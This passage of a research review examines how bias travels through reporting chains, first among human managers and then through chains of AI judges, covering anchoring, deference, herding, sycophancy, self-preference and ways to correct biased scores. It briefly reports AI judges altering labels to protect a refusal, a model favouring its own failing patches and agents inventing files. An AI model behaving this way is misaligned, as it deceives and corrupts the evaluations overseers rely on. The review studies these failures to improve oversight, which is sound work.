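The order of people in the reporting chain can change the final decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. The director has to decide whether to launch the payroll software in June, and there is a 60 percent chance that it is ready. The director would delay the launch if that chance fell to 50 percent or less, and the division head would delay only if it were 20 percent or less. The test lead always wants a delay.

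If the test lead reports directly to the director, the test lead does best by warning every time the software isn't ready and two-thirds of the time when it is. After a warning, the software has a 50 percent chance of being ready, just low enough for the director to delay it. The director makes the right decision 60 percent of the time, the same as with no report.

If the report has to go through the division head, such weak warnings never reach the director. The test lead has to make them more reliable by giving a false warning in only one-sixth of the cases where the software is ready. After a warning, there is then a 20 percent chance that the software is ready, and the division head passes the warning on. The director is right 90 percent of the time.

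If the same two subordinates switch places, the division head learns the facts first and reports to the test lead, who reports to the director. The division head expects the test lead to turn any honest report into frequent warnings, and so reveals nothing. The director is again right only 60 percent of the time.

Mahzoon found that when the director faces a yes-or-no choice like this one, a few pivotal people determine how much information reaches the director, however long the chain is. A director adding one person at the top of the chain, such as a vice president, should choose someone who leans the same way as the director, but more strongly than anyone else in the chain who leans that way. In the simplest version of the model, with only two possible states of the world, adding more people brings no further benefit.

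### Evidence that people can hide but not fake

Squintani (2025), in *Strategic Disclosure in Networks*, studies reporting chains in which each person can pass on or withhold evidence that nobody can alter, such as a signed cost estimate. The evidence always reaches the decision maker if everyone in the chain wants a higher decision than the decision maker does, or if everyone wants a lower one. If some want a higher decision and others a lower one, they will withhold some evidence.

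Suppose everyone below the director wants a larger grant than the director does. The director can treat a missing estimate as a sign that the project needs nothing. Withholding the estimate can then only reduce the grant, so everyone passes it on, no matter how biased they are or how many of them there are.

If the payroll manager wants more for the project than the director does, and the division head wants less, the director cannot interpret silence in a way that discourages both of them from staying silent. Assuming that the project needs little would punish the manager but reward the division head.

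Squintani works out the case in which every need between zero and the maximum is equally likely. Suppose the maximum is $1 million, the manager wants $200,000 more than the director, and the division head wants $100,000 less. The director sees every estimate above $400,000 and none below it, and grants $200,000 when no estimate arrives. The manager hides estimates below $200,000 because hiding them brings in more money, and the division head hides those between $200,000 and $400,000 because hiding them saves money. If the two biases were in opposite directions and both larger than $250,000, no estimate would reach the director.

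If this division head were replaced by one who wanted $800,000 more than the director did, the director would learn every estimate. In the cheap-talk example, the same person made the report useless. So whether a strong bias does harm depends on whether people can make things up, as well as on whom they disagree with.

Only the most extreme person on each side affects how much the director learns. Adding ten managers whose preferences lie between the payroll manager's and the division head's would not change that amount. Squintani concludes that the best communication network is a line that places each person next to those whose preferences are closest to their own.

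These results depend on the director knowing that a manager who reports no estimate is hiding one. If the manager may never have had an estimate, there could be nothing to hide. Squintani cites a model by Gieczewski (2022) in which experts sometimes fail to learn the facts, and this alone prevents full disclosure.

### What a chain of AI judges would need

In all of these strategic models, people choose what to report by predicting what the next person will do with it. Adding people to the chain often does no harm. The damage depends on whose interests conflict, where those people are in the chain and what they can conceal or invent.

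The same reasoning applies to AI judges only if each judge has a preference about the final decision. The Claude judges that changed their labels to protect a refusal seem to have had one, but most of the biases in earlier experiments look more like habits. A judge would also have to know or guess who will read its verdict and how that reader will respond, and an instruction to score an answer out of 10 doesn't include either.

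The judge at the next level would have to interpret the verdict as the director does, by working out what a biased source would have said in each case. A judge that takes the score at face value cannot discount it, and a lower judge would have no reason to expect it to be discounted.

Some assumptions are easier to meet. An AI model with fixed parameters and instructions follows something like Mahzoon's reporting rule, and a developer can measure it by testing the AI model. But the AI model has not chosen the rule with the next level in mind. Squintani's model requires evidence that cannot be faked, but Guo and colleagues found agents inventing whole files, so Squintani's model could apply only where the next level can check the evidence, for example by rerunning a test.

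Advice based on these models can backfire if the judges do not anticipate one another. Suppose a developer copies Mahzoon's vice president by placing a judge that favors approval above one that issues too many warnings. The lower judge, unaware of the change, keeps issuing weak warnings, and the upper judge discards them all. The developer gets no warnings, whereas the director in the example got more reliable ones.

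Managers who share a bias, such as all wanting a larger grant, can still pass hard evidence up intact, because each expects withholding it to count against them. But a shared bias is the worst case for AI judges that simply add their own error to the score they receive, because the errors never cancel out.

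## How biased verdicts travel up a chain of AI judges

In a chain of AI judges that do not anticipate one another, how a bias changes along the chain depends on how much weight each judge gives the verdict it receives and how much bias it adds.

### Adding, averaging and diluting

Suppose judges score an answer from 1 to 7, and the first judge's score is 0.4 points too high. This is about the size of the gap that Chae and colleagues found between work labeled as a judge's own and work labeled as another model's, and all ten of their judges leaned the same way. If every later judge gives weight *w* to the score below and contributes a bias of *a*, the total bias after level *k* is

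*B*ₖ = *w* × *B*ₖ₋₁ + *a*.

The table shows what happens under four assumptions about the later judges.

| What each later judge does | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Eventual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the score and adds 0.4 (*w* = 1, *a* = 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Keeps growing |
| Gives the score half weight and adds 0.4 (*w* = ½, *a* = 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Averages the score with its own view, which is also 0.4 too high (*w* = ½, *a* = 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
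| Averages the score with its own unbiased view (*w* = ½, *a* = 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Whenever *w* is less than 1, the bias settles at *a*/(1 − *w*). It grows to the end of the scale only if every judge accepts the score below in full and then raises it. That would be odd, because each judge would have to look at the work closely enough to apply its own bias without forming its own opinion. It could happen if a developer asks each judge to adjust the previous score where necessary.

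### Repeated approvals

When each level must approve the work, a flaw gets through only if every level misses it. Suppose each judge misses 20 percent of flaws. If their errors are independent, three judges in a row all miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of flaws. If the judges are identical and always miss the same flaws, together they still miss 20 percent, so the second and third judges add cost without catching any more flaws.

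Real chains probably fall in between. If the first judge misses 20 percent of flaws, and the second and third each miss 60 percent of the flaws the previous judge missed, then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2 percent, get through. The later judges might miss so many because the flaws that got past the first judge are hard to see, or because the later judges defer to its approval. Hiding the earlier approval would reduce only the misses caused by deference.

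Each additional independent judge increases wrongful rejections, because any level can reject good work. If each judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good work, three independent judges reject 27.1 percent of it, while three identical judges reject only 10 percent. Making judges more independent therefore catches more flaws but also rejects more good work.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared ways of adding a second review, using code and documents with planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh context, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 percent. The models also differed in ability, so the gain may not come from independence alone. Reviews by the same model did better than reviews by a different model on code but worse on documents. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*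 (2026) found that votes in a panel of judges are not independent.

### Whether a senior judge overrules the level below

In a chain, a senior judge usually receives other models' opinions along with the work. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how eight recent models use this material. In its benchmark, RI-Bench, a model plays the chair of a scientific conference, a Supreme Court judge or the chair of a parliamentary committee. The researchers prepared the material from lower levels in advance and changed one feature at a time, over 12,392 runs.

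The conference test used 118 real submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The models were given each paper, the authors' reply to reviewers and four reviews written by another AI model. Three of the reviews were generic and argued against the conference's actual decision. The fourth cited specific passages of the paper and argued for that decision. An area chair read everything and made a recommendation. A program chair then read the same material, along with the recommendation, and made the final decision.

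The program chairs followed the generic majority in 457 of 944 decisions, or 48 percent. They would have reached some of these decisions anyway, since models that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference 31 percent of the time. The reviews therefore account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. The difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made little difference, so the models were responding to what the reviews argued. They could also recognize a better argument. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, the models favored the specific side more often than they would have from the paper alone. But larger majorities of generic reviews overcame this preference. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, a lone specific review lost to two generic ones 28 percent of the time, to three 53 percent of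 the time, and to four 62 percent of the time.

Xie and colleagues had first tried real votes, using 119 papers on which reviewers had split three to one. They swapped which side had the specific reviews and which had the generic ones, and the models' decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs. The models may have counted votes, but the real majority usually matched the conference's decision, so the models may instead have agreed with the majority after reading the paper.

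Listing the chairs' duties, including the duty to decide independently, reduced how often they followed the majority to 28 percent, slightly below the 34 percent expected from the paper alone under the same instructions. The chairs also followed well-argued majorities less often, 91 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.

The program chair, at the second level, agreed with the area chair in 933 of the 944 cases. When instructed to override any recommendation that merely counted votes, the program chair still agreed in 891 of 939. The area chair's bias reached the final decision almost unchanged, as it would if the program chair shared the bias or simply deferred to the area chair.

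The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Each model apparently served as both chairs, so the program chair may have agreed because the same model was reading the same material again. Having the program chair decide without seeing the recommendation would show how much of the agreement was due to deference.

### Caveats that disappear and errors that don't spread

Senior judges also summarize, and their summaries can omit important information. For 120 inquiries by committees of the UK Parliament, Xie and colleagues took one claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrote it to include two caveats, such as a small sample or a limited time period. A model acting as committee chair then wrote a report on all the evidence. On average, the reports dropped both caveats from 47 percent of the claims they cited. The rate was 20 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 65 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash.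 Listing the chair's duties lowered the average to 33 percent.

These figures are better used to compare models than as absolute rates. Three people checked a sample of the reports, and their individual estimates of the loss ranged from 14 to 85 percent, though their majority verdict also came to 47 percent.

Lost caveats could accumulate in a longer chain, because a judge that sees only the report cannot restore them. If each of three levels stripped the caveats from 47 percent of the claims that still had any, about 15 percent of the claims that started with caveats would reach the top with one. This calculation assumes, as Williamson does, that the same share is lost at every link. But Xie and colleagues tested only one link, and later losses might be smaller if the caveats that survive the first summary are the most prominent ones.

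The models did much better with errors they could check. In 120 Supreme Court cases, the researchers misstated one procedural fact in one side's argument, usually what the lower court had decided. The AI judge also had the correct record. Of 3,832 rulings, 111 (2.9 percent) repeated the error as fact, and three of the eight models produced 81 of those. The models may have remembered some of the cases from training, so the result does not prove that they checked the record.

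Most rulings avoided the error without pointing it out. Only 9 percent corrected it explicitly, though 25 percent did when the instructions listed the judge's duties. A reader one level up would therefore rarely learn that one side's argument was unreliable.

More capable models were not always better at handling material from lower in the chain. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent index of general ability but last on RI-Bench's overall score.

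### The pull of an earlier score

A judge may also change its verdict because it sees an earlier one on the same work, which is called anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* measured this by having eight models score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 needed to pass. One version of the prompt also said that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from the failing range, so it revealed nothing about the answer.

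Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt said that the text was a revision and included an earlier failing score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell by only 0.03 points. The failing score explains only part of the drop. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also included a failing score.

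If judges average an earlier score with their own view, their scores should rise and fall with the earlier one. GPT-4.1 roughly did this on one summary, where its score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, implying a *w* of about a quarter. With weights this small, an error shrinks quickly from one judge to the next. A first score 2 points too low would lower the second by about 0.5 points and the third by about 0.14.

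On the creative writing, however, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to the failure itself, whatever the margin. A chain of judges like this could repeat a mistake indefinitely. Suppose that seeing any failing score lowers a judge's own score by 0.64 points, as it did here on average. An answer worth 4.5 that wrongly fails once would get 3.86 from the next judge, which is another failing score. Every later judge would also give it 3.86, so the bias would neither grow nor disappear. An answer worth 5 would get 4.36 and pass.

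The study used only failing scores, so it does not show whether an earlier pass makes a judge more lenient. It also tested the effect of wrong labels, using hand-checked messages from a company's marketing compliance system. An older AI classifier had mislabeled 222 of these. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it did not see the old label and 25 when it did, so seeing the label reduced corrections by about 48 percent.

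That is 23 messages. GPT-4.1 would have mislabeled the other 174 even without seeing the old label, because it mostly failed on the same messages as the older classifier. It correctly labeled 76 percent of the messages that the classifier had got right. Hiding the first verdict removes deference, but most of the errors these two judges shared came from messages that were hard for both.

An earlier label could also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 labeled correctly on its own, it switched 17 (10 percent) to the wrong label. With a warning to ignore earlier labels, it switched 7 of 163. But a similar warning did not reduce the drop in scores on the summary, and asking GPT-4.1 to analyze the summary step by step made the drop larger.

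### Verdicts that become precedents

Earlier verdicts can influence decisions about different cases too. A company might show a model past decisions on similar requests to keep new decisions consistent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this with 65 borderline requests under nine real policies on matters such as refunds and warranties. Each request came with three nearly identical past cases, and the researchers switched the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve".

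Marking the past cases as approved instead of denied raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed its advertised online mode. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

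The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak in comparison.

If a system stores its own decisions and retrieves them later, one mistaken approval can lead to more, and each of those becomes another precedent. The danger is greatest when a new request is nearly identical to a past one. In a separate run, switching the decisions in the past cases changed the approval rate by 43 points when those cases resembled the new request, but by 9 when they resembled a different request under the same policy.

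### Three levels of critics

Checking a critique may be easier than writing one. If so, errors should shrink as they move up a chain. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with up to three levels of critics. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own. A second-level critic also reads two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic reads everything below it.

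The chain worked well for people. On high-school mathematics problems, the original answers were correct 66 percent of the time, first-level critics 83 percent, second-level critics 91 percent and third-level critics 94 percent. A majority vote among seven original answers, which takes about as much work as one third-level critique, was right 86 percent of the time, so having more answers to choose from doesn't fully explain the later critics' accuracy.

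Two small AI models, now far behind the best, gained much less. On mathematics problems that were hard for Qwen2.5-14B, its accuracy rose from 31.7 percent for its original answers to only 35.9 percent at the third level. The table shows how often each critic gave the right answer, depending on whether the two answers it received from the level below were right.

| Model | Answers from below | First-level critic | Second-level critic | Third-level critic |
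|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Both right | 64.3% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Both wrong | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

When the two answers from the level below agreed, the critics nearly always accepted them, except for Gemma at the first level. When the answers disagreed, the critics did little better than chance. When both answers were wrong, the third level corrected no more than 3 percent of them. Qwen behaved much like a chain of identical judges, in that extra levels didn't make the errors larger but removed few of them.

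The people in this study had no stake in which answer won, unlike a manager who wants a bigger budget. Different people also worked at different levels, so a critic could often see a mistake that someone else had missed, whereas each AI model was criticizing its own output.

### How sycophancy spreads in a discussion

In some systems, models discuss a question before they reach a verdict. If a user states an opinion, a sycophantic model may repeat it, and the other models may then mistake the repetition for independent support. Similarly, a director might hear three managers recommend a supplier without realizing that all three were repeating the director's own remark.

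In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) studied such discussions among six small and medium-sized models. A user endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model first decided alone whether the user was right. The models then saw one another's answers and could change their own over several more rounds.

Accuracy fell as the discussion went on because the models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When each model was given a ranking of how sycophantic the others were, accuracy rose during the discussion, and the final majority verdict was 10.5 percentage points more accurate than without the ranking. The rankings reduced the influence of the two small Llama models and increased that of the larger Qwen models. They may have worked partly by making the models take into account that users can be wrong, although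 random rankings helped less.

Placing a judge over AI debaters can improve accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B in five-round debates. Adding a judge raised accuracy by 1.6 to 6.5 percentage points over debate alone when there were two debaters, but by less than 2 points when there were three.

When two debaters started with one right and one wrong answer, the judge ended up with the wrong one 36 to 46 percent of the time. Picking between the two at random would have failed 50 percent of the time. Telling the judge to be more agreeable or more independent made little difference.

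Debaters who abandoned a correct answer tended to copy their opponent's reasoning. Across debates on one dataset, the rate at which debaters gave up correct answers correlated at 0.90 with how much they echoed others, as rated by another AI model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which studied debates among copies of the same model, also found that sycophantic conformity was one way discussion made reasoning worse.

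This deference may not come from training on human ratings, in which case its origin differs from that of a yes man's deference. Kumarappan and Mujoo found in *Not Just RLHF* that apparent agreement among other models, and the way a prompt presents their answers, can make a model abandon a correct answer. This happened 44 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the setup. Base models, which have not yet been trained on human ratings, showed the same pattern, and the later training partly reduced it.

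### Herding

The longest sequences of AI verdicts come from a study of herding, which is when people or models follow earlier choices instead of their own judgment. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. They gave 13 models the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs. Each agent, a single run of a model with its own invented personality, picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

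For each model, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. In 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each, the agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Half of the worlds listed the songs in random order and half by popularity.

The researchers measured how far the recommendations in each world departed from independent choices. If *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of the recommendations in a world with visible counts, and *r*ᵢ is its share when agents choose alone, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

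*p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ).

For example, if two songs would each get half the recommendations from independent agents but visible counts lead to an 80–20 split, the divergence is 0.19. A 90–10 split gives 0.37.

On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the people in Music Lab when the order was random, and about four times as much when the most popular songs came first. Stronger models herded less. With titles listed by popularity, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high.

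Early choices had lasting effects. When songs were ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later success better than the independent agents' choices did for all 13 models. In 15 of 16 worlds, people's choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment, but the models' choices did not do so consistently.

Bias and noise were separate in the formula for scores, but here noise turns into bias, because a few chance recommendations at the start can determine which songs later agents notice. Agents read the lyrics of only the songs they had picked, so they might never read those of an unpopular song. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding. A chain of judges has a similar weakness if its upper levels review only the items that lower levels send them.

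The comparison with people is rough, since the people listened to music and chose songs to download, while the models read lyrics. The setup is also not quite a chain of command, because each agent saw a running total instead of a verdict it was supposed to check, and there was no correct answer.

### Longer chains and missing measurements

Few studies have followed a bias through more than two levels. RI-Bench's longest chain has two chairs, and the anchoring study has one earlier and one later verdict. Wen and colleagues tested up to three levels of critics, but they measured accuracy rather than how a bias moves through the chain.

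*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) comes closest to a longer test. It placed four agents in a row, each running on the same model, and used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to measure how lopsided their answers were. It also tested a seven-agent arrangement that began with a judge, passed through agents playing roles such as doctor and lawyer, and ended with a summarizer. In both arrangements, bias increased along the chain. This is evidence of compounding, but the agents were developing an answer together, which gives each of them more room to add its own slant than checking finished work would.

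Using different models in the same chain may not stop bias from growing. According to *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), Li, Gao and Wang combined a reasoning model with a smaller model and found that bias still grew, at a rate between those of the two models on their own. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that a whole system could show more gender bias in its decisions than its individual agents did. Adding a step to arbitrate between the agents helped, within limits.

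Nobody appears to have measured self-preference across several levels of AI judges. The experiments on self-preference and authorship labels, including the one by Chae and colleagues, each tested a single level. Their results cannot simply be multiplied by the length of a chain, because the effect depends largely on which model is used at each level and what information it is given.

Suppose one model writes an answer, judges it, and then reviews its own judgment. The reviewer could favor the answer for the same reason the judge did. If that were its only bias, averaging its own view with the judge's score would leave the bias unchanged. But the reviewer might also favor the judgment because it wrote that too, especially if the judgment appears earlier in the same conversation, where self-attribution bias could make it more lenient and so less likely to correct the judge's mistakes. A reviewer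 that received only a score would have no text of its own to recognize, but it would also have no evidence for correcting the score.

A direct test would need answers of known quality and a chain of at least three levels. At each level, researchers could vary whether the model had written the answer, the evaluation passed up from the level below, both or neither. To separate self-preference from difficulty with the question, they could replace the model's own wrong answers with other models' equally wrong ones, as Roytburg and colleagues did. Comparing results with the lower verdicts visible and hidden would show how much of any increase in bias came from deference.

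## Whether the receiver can correct for a known bias

A receiver who cannot prevent a bias may still be able to correct for it. The director can add back the two weeks that the payroll manager always leaves out, and a developer can subtract half a point from every score given by a judge that always scores half a point too high. Correction is harder when the bias differs from item to item, or when different facts lead to the same report. If the manager writes "on track" for any delay shorter than a month, the director cannot work out from the report whether a project is a day late or three weeks late.

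### Constant and varying errors

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated a judge that scored answers about 0.7 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5, compressed the range of its scores, and gave some long answers a bonus. Using 100 answers with known reference scores, Morandi fitted a straight line:

corrected score = 1.10 + 0.86 × judge's score.

The correction turns a 3 into a 3.68. On 200 other answers, it reduced the error in the overall average from 0.71 points to 0.04. But the average error on a single answer fell only from 0.74 points to 0.36, and using 1,500 known scores instead of 100 did not reduce it further. A flexible curve fitted to the same 1,500 scores reduced it to 0.32. Much of the remaining error came from noise and the length bonus, which a developer cannot detect from the score alone.

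A judge's overall bias can also change with the share of work that is good, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose an AI judge passes 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work. If 30 percent of the work is good, the judge passes 41 percent of all the work, which is 11 points too high. If 90 percent is good, it passes 83 percent, which is 7 points too low. A developer who always subtracted 11 points would estimate in the second case that 72 percent of the work is good, which is 18 points too low.

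*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a better correction. If *q*₁ is the share of good work that the judge passes and *q*₀ is the share of bad work that it fails, then

true share of good work = (share passed + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the first case this gives (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 30 percent, as it should. The developer has to estimate both rates from work of known quality, and needs more of it when the judge is close to guessing. The formula corrects the total but does not show which verdicts are wrong. It also assumes the rates stay the same. A judge that is shown an expert's opinion in some prompts but not others will have different rates for the two groups, and since judges rarely mention such cues, the developer has to keep track of which prompts contain them.

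### Appraisals that everyone knows are inflated

Managers tend to rate their staff generously. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite research in which 60 to 70 percent of employees received one of the top two grades on a five-grade scale. In their model, the manager wants to be accurate but minds underrating an employee more than overrating one.

In their example, employees' competence averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8. Alice, the manager, measures it with an error whose standard deviation is 6, and she minds underrating six times as much as overrating. She first allows for luck. Competence explains 8² / (8² + 6²), or 64 percent, of the variation in what she measures, so she estimates each employee's competence as

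50 + 0.64 × (measured performance − 50).

Barry's measurement of 60 gives an estimate of 56.4, and Bob's measurement of 40 gives 43.6. Alice then adds 5.1 points to each estimate, which reduces her chance of underrating each person to one in seven. Their final ratings are 61.5 and 48.7.

An employer who knows these numbers can subtract 5.1 points and recover Alice's estimates exactly. In the model, the employer and the employee both expect the inflation and agree on lower base pay to offset it.

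The firm still loses productivity. An extra point of competence raises an employee's expected rating by only 0.64 points, so effort brings a smaller reward. The firm could make pay rise more steeply with ratings, but luck would then affect pay more, and employees who dislike risk would want extra pay for bearing it. Golman and Bhatia find that the best contract does not fully restore the incentive to work.

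The size of the inflation also depends on the contract, because Alice, like Prendergast and Topel's supervisors, inflates ratings more when more pay depends on them. A firm that wants accurate ratings for training and hiring will therefore weaken the link between ratings and pay, and employees will work less hard. In the example, halving that link would reduce the inflation from 5.1 points to about 2.2. A firm that kept subtracting 5.1 would then underrate everyone by about 3 points.

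In the model, errors in the ratings Alice submits count as a loss to the firm. For inflation, this assumes that the firm doesn't correct the ratings, which is questionable because a firm that knew the size of the inflation could subtract it before deciding whom to train. The loss from compressed ratings does not depend on this assumption. Golman and Bhatia recommend clearer criteria, because a less noisy measure reduces both inflation and compression.

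Alice inflates her employees' ratings without changing their order. GPT-5's leniency toward its own failing patches changes the order of the patches, so rescaling the ratings can't correct it.

### Having opponents report in public

A director can also change how people report. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) considers a choice between two actions, with advisers who know the truth and face larger penalties for larger lies. A single adviser will always benefit from lying in some cases. Consulting several advisers privately can keep them honest, but not if they can discuss their stories beforehand. Vaccari proves that the only simple arrangement that avoids both problems is to have two advisers with opposite interests report in turn, with the second hearing what the first said.

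Suppose the director is deciding whether to launch the payroll software in June. The manager wants a launch and an auditor wants a delay. The auditor gains 3 points from a delay and loses 1 point for each week of exaggeration. The manager reports first. If the manager says the software isn't ready, the director delays the launch. If the manager says it is ready, the director launches unless the auditor reports that the software is at least three weeks behind.

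When the software is ready, the auditor would have to lie by at least three weeks to get a delay, and would lose at least as many points for the lie as the delay would gain. When the software is one week behind and the manager calls it ready, the auditor can claim it is three weeks behind, losing 2 points for the lie and gaining 3 from the delay. The manager's lie would fail, so the manager has no reason to tell it. Both tell the truth, and the director decides correctly.

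The assumptions are strong. Both advisers must know the exact truth, and the director must know what the auditor stands to gain and what an adviser loses by lying. If advisers lost nothing by lying, no arrangement would be fully efficient. This makes the result hard to apply to AI judges. A developer can tell two models to argue opposite sides, but neither loses anything by exaggerating. Evidence that the developer can check, such as a test that the software fails, might serve the same purpose as a penalty for lying.

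### Telling a bias from a real difference in quality

Before subtracting an AI judge's bias, a developer has to know how large it is. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the judge's own comparisons may not contain this information. They assume that a judge chooses between answers according to the sum

apparent quality = *θ* + *cx*,

where *θ* is true quality, *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and *c* is the judge's bonus for elaboration. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may be giving them a bonus. Any mixture of the two fits the verdicts equally well. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons told the researchers nothing more about the bonus.

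Corrections based on comparisons alone must assume that style is unrelated to quality. In one set of pairs, where people had deliberately made the worse answer look attractive, adjusting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and format raised its agreement with human choices from 58 to 86 percent, but the researchers needed human choices to fit the adjustment. In a set of news summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52 to 43 percent.

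One way to measure how much a judge favors elaborate writing is to have it compare a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. Since the content is the same, any preference for the elaborate version comes from its style. Chae and colleagues measured the effect of authorship labels in the same way, by swapping them on identical work.

Another solution is to keep a correction only if the corrected judge agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected judge. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never accepted a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40, it accepted only 59 percent of the useful ones. Across the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested, correction mainly helped cheap models, as the strongest ones had little of this bias to remove.

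A judge with different biases on different kinds of work needs more than one adjustment. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence so that it is approximately right within many groups of comparisons as well as overall. The method works from a numerical description of each comparison, so the developer does not have to name every group in advance. However, the method can correct only errors whose pattern shows up in that description.

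### Pulling judges toward their average

Without trusted answers, a developer can use judges to correct one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge all the answers in pairs. They turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how far one comparison moves the rating. UDA replaces the fixed *K* and the 1 or 0 with values from a small neural network. The network receives measures of how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer, so it can give less weight to a win by an answer that resembles the judge's. The researchers trained the network to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten, without human ratings.

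On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges by 63 percent and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges rated their own model anywhere from 21 percent lower to 56 percent higher than the other judges did. Afterward, the range was from 15 percent lower to 4 percent higher.

But the plain average of the ten uncorrected judges had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, so UDA is most useful to a developer who can afford to run only one judge.

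A correction can increase agreement without improving accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

This method also cannot remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose three judges' ratings of a model are off by +40, +30 and −10 points, an average of +20. Moving each rating halfway toward the average changes the errors to +30, +25 and +5. The judges now agree more closely, but their average is still 20 points too high.

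### Nine judges worth about two

Shared errors also limit what a developer gains by adding judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

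The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the usual formula for equally correlated errors, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer would need the correct answers to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

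Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about those sentences too. But when the same nine models chose the better of two answers in a test with fixed correct choices, they were again equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Averaging across a panel reduces a bias that only one member has. If one judge in nine wrote an answer and overrates it by 0.9 points, the panel's average is only 0.1 points too high. Adding judges does not reduce a bias they all share, such as a preference for machine-written résumés or deference to a note they have all read.

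### Canceling a shared bias

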